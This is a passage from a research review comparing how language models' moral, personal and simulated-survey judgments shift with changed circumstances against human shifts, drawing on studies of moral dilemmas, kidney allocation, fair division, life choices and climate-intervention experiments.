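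The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were divided between the two patients. This makes it harder to design a test of shifts, because people are often least consistent on the dilemmas where approval has room to rise or fall.

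Inconsistency also makes human shifts look smaller. Suppose that each person has a considered verdict but gives the opposite one by mistake with probability ε. If a share p would approve on reflection, the share who say so is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

so every shift shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a considered shift of 40 points appears as 32. An AI that shifted by the full 40 would seem to over-react by a quarter, although it had matched people's considered judgments exactly.

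A person who changes an answer may have thought harder about kidney allocation since the last session and now have a better one. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. The agreement between a person's models also fell as the time between sessions grew, which random slips alone would not explain. The researchers argue that an AI should follow changes that come from further thought and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that the two are hard to tell apart from a record of choices alone.

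Repeating questions is also a useful check on studies where each person sees both versions. If people slip on 10% of answers, about 18% of those whose considered verdict is the same in both versions will still give two different answers. Counting them as responding to kinship would exaggerate its effect on individuals.

### Edits that change more than the researcher intended

A language model fills in whatever a text leaves unsaid, and an edit can change what it fills in. Gui and Toubia showed this with 40 supermarket products, setting the price of each at eleven points from zero to twice the normal price. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, playing a customer, to fill in other facts, such as what it had paid last time. As the price rose, so did the last price paid, the price of the rival product and the number of days until the product expired. These things are correlated in real shops, but they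 should stay fixed in an experiment meant to measure the effect of changing only the price.

The researchers also asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they would buy the products. People bought less as the price rose, whereas GPT-4o-mini's purchases first rose and then fell. This pattern held even without the price of zero, which is rare in ordinary shops.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that someone set the price at $5 to see what happens, or that a customer happened to find it at $5, in which case the price is a clue about the shop and the product. These two questions have different answers, so if the researcher words them identically, no model can get both right, however capable it is.

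The medicine case has the same weakness. When the stranger becomes the citizen's child, a model may also assume that the citizen knows the diagnosis, has tried every legal treatment and is less likely to be dealing with a fraud. Some of its extra approval would then come from these assumptions and not from kinship. This would make the comparison between the model's shift and people's shift misleading only if people who read the case make different assumptions.

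Another problem for researchers who use language models to play survey participants is that the simulated person can also change. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old man who tries two AI health coaches, one that talks about exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. A model playing the man may make him a serious athlete with the first coach and someone less active with the second.

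In symbols, let x be a type of person and Y(a, x) that type's average response to condition a. A real experiment measures

Σ P(x) · Y(a, x)

while a simulated one measures

Σ P(x | a) · Y(a, x)

where the mix of people depends on the condition. Suppose that athletes rate any coach 3 out of 5 and everyone else rates any coach 4. If the technical coach makes the model play an athlete 80% of the time and the other coach makes it do so 20% of the time, the average ratings are 3.2 and 3.8. The second coach looks better, although nobody prefers it.

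Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking about things that the condition cannot affect, such as the simulated person's race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. The distance between the answers under the two conditions is

½ Σ |P(z | a = 1) − P(z | a = 0)|

where z runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the answers are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap, though chance alone keeps it slightly above 0 in practice. The researchers found substantial drift in most of the models they tested, which included Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They suspect that drift comes from skill at inferring a coherent situation from a few clues. If so, better models will not necessarily have less of it. But the evidence is mixed, since the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, showed very little drift in conversations about films and the most in a survey of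 political opinions.

The same check works for moral cases. A researcher can ask the AI, in separate conversations, how likely the medicine is to work, how ill the patient is and how likely the citizen is to get caught. If the answers differ between the version with the stranger and the version with the child, the edit changed more than the relationship. Asking people the same questions would show whether they make the same assumptions as the AI.

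### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to state the facts that the model might otherwise fill in. Lin and colleagues had each simulated person answer further questions about themselves, added the answers to the description and ran the experiment again. General details such as region, income and education sometimes increased the drift at first. Details related to the experiment's topic usually reduced it, although one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved in conversations.

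Stating a fact also draws attention to it. When Gui and Toubia told the model the price of a rival drink, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about other things too. In another test, the researchers increased the number of facts they gave the model about each customer from 14 to 30. Its errors shrank at first and then grew.

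Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model that the experiment draws the price at random from a stated range and shows the customer only one price. In the 2025 version of their paper, these revised instructions reduced the error for every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. The instructions also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so some of the improvement may come from that. The remedy is less suited to an AI that gives its own verdict than to one that predicts human answers, because a chatbot's users won't tell it that the patient's relationship to them came from a random draw.

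### Control edits

An AI's answers may shift simply because the text changed. To check for this, a researcher can make a second edit that should not matter, such as changing the colour of the medicine's packaging, and measure the shift in the same way. If the packaging edit moves approval by 5 points and the child edit moves it by 6, the test provides almost no evidence about kinship. The control edit should be about as long as the real one and in the same place, and people should judge it too, in case it matters to them. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their test has no such controls.

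The way a question is put can greatly affect a model's judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, examined small changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, cite this study among others for the finding that superficial format changes can reverse up to 98% of a model's judgments.

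Tennant and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, in which a user asked for advice and mentioned one reason for an action and one against it. In some conversations the user also talked about the weather, which the models rightly ignored. But reversing the order of the two reasons changed 13–22% of the judgments, depending on the model, and splitting them across two messages changed 10–24%.

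The same study has a control in the other direction, which adds a fact that a good adviser should take into account. Another language model wrote this fact to count against the advice the tested model had just given. For example, after a model advised a hotel guest to expose the hotel's unethical practices, the guest replied that there was no WiFi and that they were leaving in two hours.

In a roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities recommend combining relevant and irrelevant changes. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. A model may perform well by imitating moral discussions in its training data, so they recommend testing it on cases that its training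 data cannot have included.

Each case should then have a range of details the tester can swap in and out. Joshua May, a co-author, gave examples to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable if it keeps a surprise party secret, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model's judgment should change when the party is added but not when the day changes. This should hold across different wordings and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open form.

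This design tests whether a model responds to the right things, which is slightly different from testing whether it shifts as people do. Someone has to decide in advance that the party matters and the day doesn't. That is easy here, but people disagree about whether other details should matter, and Haas and colleagues treat the variety of moral views around the world as a separate problem for testers. If the size of the shift matters, the design also needs human answers to the same pairs of cases.

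### Comparing weights instead of shifts

All of these methods compare shifts directly. A researcher can instead estimate the weights that produce them, such as w in the simple model of a judge. If the benefit is again 1 for the stranger and 3 for the child, the log-odds shifts of 1.79 and 0.29 give a w of about 0.90 for people and 0.14 for the AI. The researcher can also use an estimated weight to predict judgments in cases that nobody tested, such as a neighbour with a benefit of 2.

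Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, apply this idea to how people spend their day. Their human data come from 4,307 participants in the American Time Use Survey. They gave language models the same people's age, education, earnings, sex, race and marital status, and asked the models to divide 1,440 minutes among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They then assumed that everyone divides the day according to the same formula:

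share of the day for activity j = vⱼ / (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Here vⱼ is how much the person values activity j, calculated as a weighted sum of their characteristics. The researchers found the weights that best fit the human data, did the same for each model's answers, and compared each model's weights with the human ones.

Qi and colleagues mainly use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Like a correlation, it ignores the overall size of the weights, so they also report the average absolute difference between them. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 for work and an average difference of 0.094. Qwen-2.5 was furthest away, with an average difference of 0.189 and negative cosine similarity for all three activities compared. Both models are much older than the best ones of late 2026.

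The weights can also show where a mismatch comes from, which an overall accuracy score would not. In the human data, being Black had a positive weight for leisure (0.164), while the weight for DeepSeek-V3 was negative (−0.119).

The results depend on the formula, though. Qi and colleagues set all the weights for "everything else" to zero as a baseline. Taken literally, the formula would then leave no time for everything else, which is a reason for some caution about the sizes of the weights. A single weight on closeness also describes people badly if they follow a rule such as "always for family, never for strangers", and two such weights can match even when the judgments differ.

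The time-use data also compare different people, not the same people in different circumstances. Married people differ from unmarried ones in other ways too, and the weight on marriage absorbs some of those differences, so weights from a survey like this don't show how someone's day would change if they married. Qi and colleagues mention the Lucas critique as a reason to estimate weights, because weights that describe real preferences should stay the same when circumstances change. But to measure change agreement with weights, a researcher would still have to vary the circumstance at random, as in the medicine test, and fit the formula to the answers.

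## Evidence from moral and personal choices

*MoCa*, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), was an early comparison of how human and AI judgments shift with circumstances. They took stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled each with the factors the original experimenters had varied, such as whether the person who caused an accident had broken a rule. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but weighed the factors quite differently from people. Researchers have since compared human and AI shifts in moral dilemmas, dividing goods, allocating donor kidneys and choosing between whole lives. The results range from AI shifts in the wrong direction to close matches with human shifts.

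### Consequences, emotions and relationships

In one of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and in the relational version the hostages are your family. The 302 dilemmas have 269 consequentialist variations, 138 emotional ones and 178 relational ones.

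In November 2025 the researchers put these cases to 22 models, from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 leaned towards keeping the moral rule. The variations moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Strict models shifted about as much as permissive ones, so a developer can't assume that circumstances will have little effect on a model that usually keeps the rules.

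On average, the models shifted most when the description spelled out the consequences and least when it involved someone close, while the people in the survey did the opposite. But the survey's 20 dilemmas covered only four moral rules, those on killing, taking away someone's freedom, breaking the law and doing one's duty. A fairer comparison uses the models' shifts on dilemmas about the same four rules and weights each rule equally.

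| Average shift in percentage points | Consequences | Emotion | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 dilemmas | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| 22 models, all dilemmas about the same four rules | 9.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The order is still reversed. The models respond to consequences about as strongly as people do, but only about half as strongly to relationships.

The human averages are uncertain, though, with 95% confidence intervals of 4 to 13 points for consequences, 4 to 18 for emotion and 5 to 19 for relationships. The order of these three factors among people could therefore be due to chance, and even the gap between 5.8 and 12.2 is not firmly established. Most respondents were also European and under 35.

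The instructions, which asked respondents to go with their gut feeling, may also have affected the results. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that emotion and closeness act on quick intuitions, whereas people weigh consequences more slowly. With more time, people might have shifted more for consequences. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, but this seems to matter less. Turning reasoning on changed GPT-5.1's average shifts by less than 1.5 points. The largest change was in Qwen3-8B, whose shift for consequences fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

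GPT-5.1 was one of the least responsive models. Over the full set of dilemmas, its approval shifted by 5.3 percentage points for consequences, 3.7 for emotion and 4.7 for relationships. These figures may understate how much circumstances affect its judgments, because its approval is usually close to 0% or 100%. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

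Individual dilemmas show bigger mismatches between people and models than the averages do. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's choices moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. In another, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are at risk. All three variations changed people's choices a lot but barely affected the models' choices. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that models treat the order as binding because their training rewards following instructions. In dilemmas about assisted death, vivid descriptions of agony swayed people but not most models, which they suggest may also be a result of training, in this case safety training.

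Models also over-react in cases that people consider settled. When human approval of breaking a rule is already near 100%, a more cautious model has more room to shift, so it can appear far more responsive than people even if both give a new detail the same weight.

### Small edits that change the meaning

Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios while keeping most of the words. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." was changed to end with "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

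The human ratings came from 374 Americans, each of whom saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model that another team had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. They asked each model ten times.

| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average size of the shift |
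|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

All four models matched people's judgments almost perfectly on the original scenarios but changed their own judgments much less than people did on the reworded ones. CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning.

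Some of the results don't fit that conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when someone set traps for rats instead of stray cats. When a student copied a classmate's notes instead of the answer sheet, its rating rose by 1.43 points, compared with 0.97 for humans. Its ratings reflected the new meaning in these cases, though not consistently.

The fall in the correlations is also partly due to the scenarios. People rated all but one of the original scenarios more than 2 points from the middle of the scale, but they rated 28 of the 30 reworded ones within 2 points of it. A narrower range of ratings can lower a correlation by itself, as in the earlier example. The average size of the shift is better evidence of under-reaction because it doesn't have this problem.

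Many of the reworded scenarios are also strange. In one, someone closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. It may be sensible for a model to read "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although it was told that surprising words were not errors. But the models also missed ordinary edits. People rated someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 and someone who campaigns to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81.

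A model that ranks cases as people do may still attribute different motives to the characters in them. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these versions as people did, but they rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly linked to judgments of character than they were in people. If a new version of the story hinted at rivalry between the doctor and the hospital, these four models might lower their ratings of the doctor's character less than people would.

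### Shifts in the wrong direction

The models in these studies mostly shifted in the same direction as people, but by too much or too little. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found shifts in the opposite direction, some of them in advanced reasoning models.

Participants had to imagine being one of four pirates who divide ten items of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you, and you receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to you. Your share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. But it might not be envy-free, because another pirate's bundle could be worth $90 to you. The human answers came from an earlier study in which 150 people each judged ten such divisions. Each model answered the same questions in the same order.

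The researchers varied two circumstances. Some participants saw only their own share, while others saw everyone's. Some also learned how much the other pirates valued their own bundles and the participant's. The researchers also varied the question. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others chose to keep it or swap with another pirate. Keeping it counted as finding it fair. The table shows how each change affected the percentage of shares judged fair, and how often each model's individual answers matched the corresponding person's.

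| | Seeing everyone's share | Learning others' valuations | Choosing whether to swap | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +6 | −11 | −42 | |
| Phi-4-14B | +33 | −11 | −37 | 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +39 | −5 | −14 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12 | −11 | −16 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-70B | −4 | −15 | −22 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −19 | +17 | +21 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −15 | −5 | −2 | 60% |
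| GPT-5.6-Terra | −14 | −4 | −4 | 61% |

People's judgments barely changed when they saw everyone's share, and the 6-point rise was not statistically significant. Two of the smaller models became far more accepting, while the three advanced reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra, became significantly less accepting. DeepSeek-R1's judgments moved in the opposite direction to people's in all three comparisons.

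Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4, which helps to explain this. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they also saw the other shares, they could compare bundles, and the advanced models often rejected a proportional share if they could see one they would have preferred. When asked whether to swap, the three models mostly considered their own payoff, except when the division was already envy-free.

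When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Many people made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. These models respond strongly to changes in their own payoff and hardly at all to chances to help someone else.

People also accepted more shares as fair to begin with, 80% compared with 33% for GPT-5.6-Terra when participants saw only their own share. The model therefore had more room to rise and less to fall, so the sizes of the shifts should be compared with some caution. The different starting points don't as easily explain why the shifts went in opposite directions, because people and the model both had room to move either way. The general pattern of judgments held when the setting changed from pirates to siblings, competitors or refugees, so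 the pirate story is unlikely to be the cause.

### One factor at a time

A model's judgment can also shift wrongly because a single circumstance determines it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had several models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, then compared those choices with ones people had made in earlier studies. The patients differed in traits such as age, number of dependants, health and drinking habits. The models prioritized these traits very differently than people did.

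The researchers presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They sometimes varied one trait alone and sometimes mixed several, according to *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State's news service (Fetzer, 2026). Hadi Hosseini, who led the work, told the university that models tend to "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits", while people balance several.

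Suppose a model is choosing which of two patients should get a kidney, and it always picks the one who drinks less. If the other patient had three young children, many people would change their choice, but the model never would. It would reverse its choice if the other patient drank even slightly less than the first. The model under-reacts to most circumstances and over-reacts to one, and a test that varied only drinking habits would reveal only the over-reaction.

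In some comparisons, participants could also choose to flip a coin. People often expressed indecision when they could, but the models almost never did. This also affects how much the models' judgments shift. If one more dependant raises the share of people who favour a patient from 50% to 60%, a model that always answers the same question the same way can't match that change. Its choice either stays the same, a shift of zero, or reverses, a shift of 100 points. The same problem would arise with any dilemma that divides people.

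Dickerson and colleagues found that training on a small number of human choices often made the models both more accurate and more likely to express indecision. Training can therefore reduce the mismatch, although better accuracy on similar comparisons doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the weights people use.

### Choosing between lives

The most favourable evidence comes from choices about how to live. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and GPT-5.4 to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. Each story describes a person's work, family, friendships and death in several paragraphs. The researchers started from 28 stories, randomly varied the person's income, age at death and year of death, and randomly added sentences about hardship at work or good health.

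The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the American adult population in age, gender, race, education and income. The people made their choices in 2025. GPT-5.4 made its choices in 2026, before the researchers published the human results, so it could not have learned them from its training data.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and a person agreed about 66% of the time. People are inconsistent, so the model's higher agreement doesn't mean that it understands people better than they understand each other. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that without this noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in a pair. They estimate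 that GPT-5.4 picks the life this majority would prefer about 86% of the time, with a standard error of 12 percentage points.

Abdel Haq and colleagues then estimated how much each circumstance affects the choice. In the next table, a value of 1 means that the circumstance affects GPT-5.4's choices as much as people's. The second column corrects for random answers, which shrink the measured effects to about 70% of their true size in people's choices and 91% in GPT-5.4's.

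| | GPT-5.4's response relative to people's | After adjusting for random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Longer life | 1.84 | 1.41 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Without the adjustment, GPT-5.4 seems to over-react to income by about a quarter, but with it the model responds to income almost as people do. It still responds too strongly to a longer life, and it responds too weakly to hardship. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the model tends to follow the majority's preference and so responds more uniformly than a population whose members disagree.

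Another way to remove the effect of random answers is to divide each response by the response to income, since random answers shrink both in the same proportion. The ratio measures how much income someone would trade for a longer life or an easier job. GPT-5.4 valued longer life about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship about 31% less. For example, if people would give up 2% of their income for a slightly longer life, GPT-5.4 would give up about 2.9%. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either equal valuations or a substantial difference. The human responses to good health and year of birth were too uncertain to compare.

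GPT-5.4 matched people more closely on the stories as wholes. The researchers estimated how much income would make up for the difference between each of the 28 lives and the average one, holding randomised circumstances such as income and age at death equal. The human valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's, and the slope between them was 1.00. GPT-5.4 therefore captured much of what people value in a life, including relationships, careers and ways of dying, and its valuations were on roughly the same scale as theirs.

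Story order also biased GPT-5.4, about five times as strongly as it biased humans and in the opposite direction. Because the order varied independently of the lives' other features, this bias should not distort the estimates for income or longevity, but it could easily change the answer to a single question.

These results may be more favourable than those on moral dilemmas partly because people write so much about good and bad lives. The larger human sample also helps, because it lets researchers estimate average effects that 20 dilemmas and 132 respondents could not estimate precisely. Model choice matters too, since two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, gave broadly similar results to GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini did worse. GPT-4o-mini also shifted least when researchers reworded the moral scenarios.

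The match holds for the average American but not for individuals. Telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children didn't noticeably improve the results, even when the researchers added answers to eight attitude questions.

### Does level agreement predict change agreement?

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas is "largely detached" from its agreement with them on shifts. They measure agreement on the originals by sorting approval rates into three classes (below 40%, 40% to 60%, and above 60%) and counting how often the model and people fall into the same class. They measure agreement on shifts with the rank correlation described earlier, over the 20 dilemmas in the survey. The results vary across the 22 models, as can be seen in five of them.

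| | Agreement on original dilemmas | Shift correlation: consequences | Shift correlation: emotion | Shift correlation: relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agrees with people on 7 of the 20 original dilemmas, while GPT-4o-mini agrees on 13. But when the consequences or emotion in a dilemma change, OpenHermes's judgments shift more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's do. Sauter and Schirmer use OpenHermes as their main example of how a model can do well on one kind of agreement and poorly on the other.

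However, the example depends on the three classes. On the original dilemmas, OpenHermes's approval differs from people's by an average of 25.7 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's by 27.3. OpenHermes is slightly closer to people by this measure, so its better shifts are less surprising.

The full set of 22 models gives a stronger test. Models that agree with people more on the original dilemmas tend to shift more as people do. The rank correlation between that agreement and the average of the three shift correlations is 0.58. The correlation is weaker for each kind of variation alone, at 0.36 for consequences, 0.42 for emotion and 0.33 for relationships. It is also weaker, at 0.26, when agreement is measured by average distance from human approval instead of by the three classes. The phrase "partially decoupled" in the paper's appendix describes these figures better than "largely detached".

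Even this may understate the connection, because the human shifts are noisy. On the assumptions described earlier, each shift has a standard error of about 11 or 12 points. Across the 20 dilemmas, the measured shifts had a standard deviation of about 11 points for consequences, 15 for emotion and 16 for relationships. The differences between dilemmas for consequences could therefore all be noise, and people may have shifted by the same amount in each one. For emotion and relationships, about half of the variation could be real, and a model that shifted exactly as people do would have a correlation of only about 0.6 or 0.7 with the measured human shifts. OpenHermes's 0.61 for emotion is close to that limit.

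The correlations for the models are also uncertain because each is based on only 20 dilemmas. A single correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 do. With so few dilemmas, the survey can't rule out a relationship between level agreement and change agreement or measure its strength precisely.

OpenHermes, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct provide better evidence that models can agree with people about equally often on the original dilemmas but respond differently when circumstances change. All three started from the same pretrained model, and they agree with people on 35%, 40% and 35% of the original dilemmas, but their shift correlations for emotion are 0.61, 0.22 and −0.01. Their later training differed, and it may have changed how they respond to circumstances without much effect on their agreement with people on the originals. With 20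 dilemmas, some of the difference could still be chance.

In the fair-division study, Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-70B matched people's individual answers most often. Their shifts in the three comparisons were also closest to people's, differing by about 11 points on average. DeepSeek-R1 matched people least often, and its shifts differed by about 39 points. Matching people's answers limits how far a model's shifts can differ from theirs in this study, because Han and colleagues measured the matches over all versions of the task, whereas Sauter and Schirmer measured agreement only on the original dilemmas.

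Gemma-3-27B matched people's answers 56% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them 55% of the time. But Gemma's answers shifted in the same direction as people's in all three comparisons, while DeepSeek-R1's shifted in the opposite direction each time. A developer who compared only the match rates would miss this difference.

The life-story study found a similar mismatch within a single model. GPT-5.4's choices matched people's about 68% of the time when it reasoned first and 66% when it answered directly. But it valued a longer life about 127% more than people did when it reasoned, compared with 45% more when it answered directly, and only the first difference was statistically significant. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model identify the most striking features of a life but doesn't help it weigh income against longevity, which may depend more on intuition. A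 developer who chose the mode that better predicts people's choices would therefore get the one whose valuation of longer life is further from theirs.

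## Evidence from simulated experiments and automated graders

In most of the studies so far, a model judged cases for itself, but social scientists also use language models in place of experiment participants. They describe a person to the model, such as a 39-year-old American man with a university education and conservative views, and ask how he would answer a survey. They repeat this for many simulated people and show some of them a message meant to change their minds. The predicted treatment effect is the average answer with the message minus the average answer without it. The simulated people should otherwise be alike in both conditions, but Lin and colleagues found that the message itself can change which people the model simulates.

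### Accurate answers and inaccurate effects

Li and Ji tested whether simulations that accurately reproduce people's answers also accurately reproduce the effects of interventions. They simulated an experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries had received one of 11 interventions or none. Some interventions presented arguments, such as the scientific consensus on climate change. Others described changing social norms or had participants write a letter as their future selves. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task through which participants could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

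Li and Ji gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each participant's profile and the text of any intervention the participant had received. All three are small models, far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Li and Ji also predicted the answers with two simple regressions on the same profiles.

| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in a treatment effect |
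|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ratio of the averages | 1.07 | 2.10 |

People with the same profile answer differently, so much of the error in predicting individual answers is unavoidable, and this pulls the first ratio towards 1. Suppose people typically differ from the average for their profile by 20 points. A model that is wrong about that average by 8 points has a typical error of √(20² + 8²) ≈ 21.5, only 8% more than a model that gets every average right. Averaging over many people removes the individual variation but not the model's 8-point error, which distorts the estimated treatment effect unless it is the same with and without the intervention.

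The second ratio also needs some caution, because the regressions had an advantage. Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each intervention to the reactions of 80% of the people who had received it, while the language models had to predict reactions from the text. The ratio of 2.10 shows how far the models fell short of real data, but it doesn't show that a regression could predict the effect of an untried intervention.

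The models also did not predict effects much better in the countries where they predicted answers better. The rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). Three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers most accurately were also among the ten where it predicted effects most accurately, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The measured effects are imprecise because each country had only about 80 people per condition, and this noise probably hides some of the relationship.

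A researcher who has no real treatment effects to compare with will probably choose a prompt by how well it reproduces ordinary answers. Li and Ji did the same with 5,093 people from the control group. In all three models, the most accurate answers came from a prompt that included the answers of six similar people. But this prompt made the estimated treatment effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2, which is about three and a half trees out of eight. This is surprising because the six people had received the same intervention as the simulated person, so their answers contained some information about its real effect.

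Another prompt had the model first infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation. This made the treatment effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But it improved the answers in some combinations and worsened them in others, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have had no clear reason to choose it.

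### What people believe and what they do

Tree planting produced the largest errors. To find out why, Li and Ji examined how the models connect beliefs with actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with tree planting. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. An intervention's effects on belief and on tree planting were also unrelated among people (−0.03) but closely related in the simulation with the values prompt (0.82). Li and Ji suggest that the models partly base their predictions of people's actions on those people's beliefs.

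This can't be the whole explanation, because the values prompt linked belief and action most closely and still gave the most accurate effects. Li and Ji also tried telling GPT-4o-mini that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes do. This reduced the error on tree planting by 2 points for one intervention, barely changed it for another, and increased it by 8 points for a third.

They then edited the interventions. When they reversed the argument about the scientific consensus so that it opposed climate action, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief fell by 4.5 points. Its predictions for tree planting showed no consistent pattern, and removing the persuasive content from the same intervention changed them more than reversing the argument did. The model's predictions seem to reflect whether a text argues for or against a belief, but not how the text will affect what people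 do.

Li and Ji repeated part of the analysis on two other experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries, and the other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries. Again, accurate simulated answers did not reliably come with accurate treatment effects. Errors in answers and errors in effects also had different sources. In the consensus experiment, the outcome accounted for only 3% of the variation in response error, compared with 64% for the country, but it accounted for 28% of the variation in treatment-effect error. All three experiments concern climate change, so the pattern may be weaker or stronger on other subjects.

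### Would a guess of "no effect" have done better?

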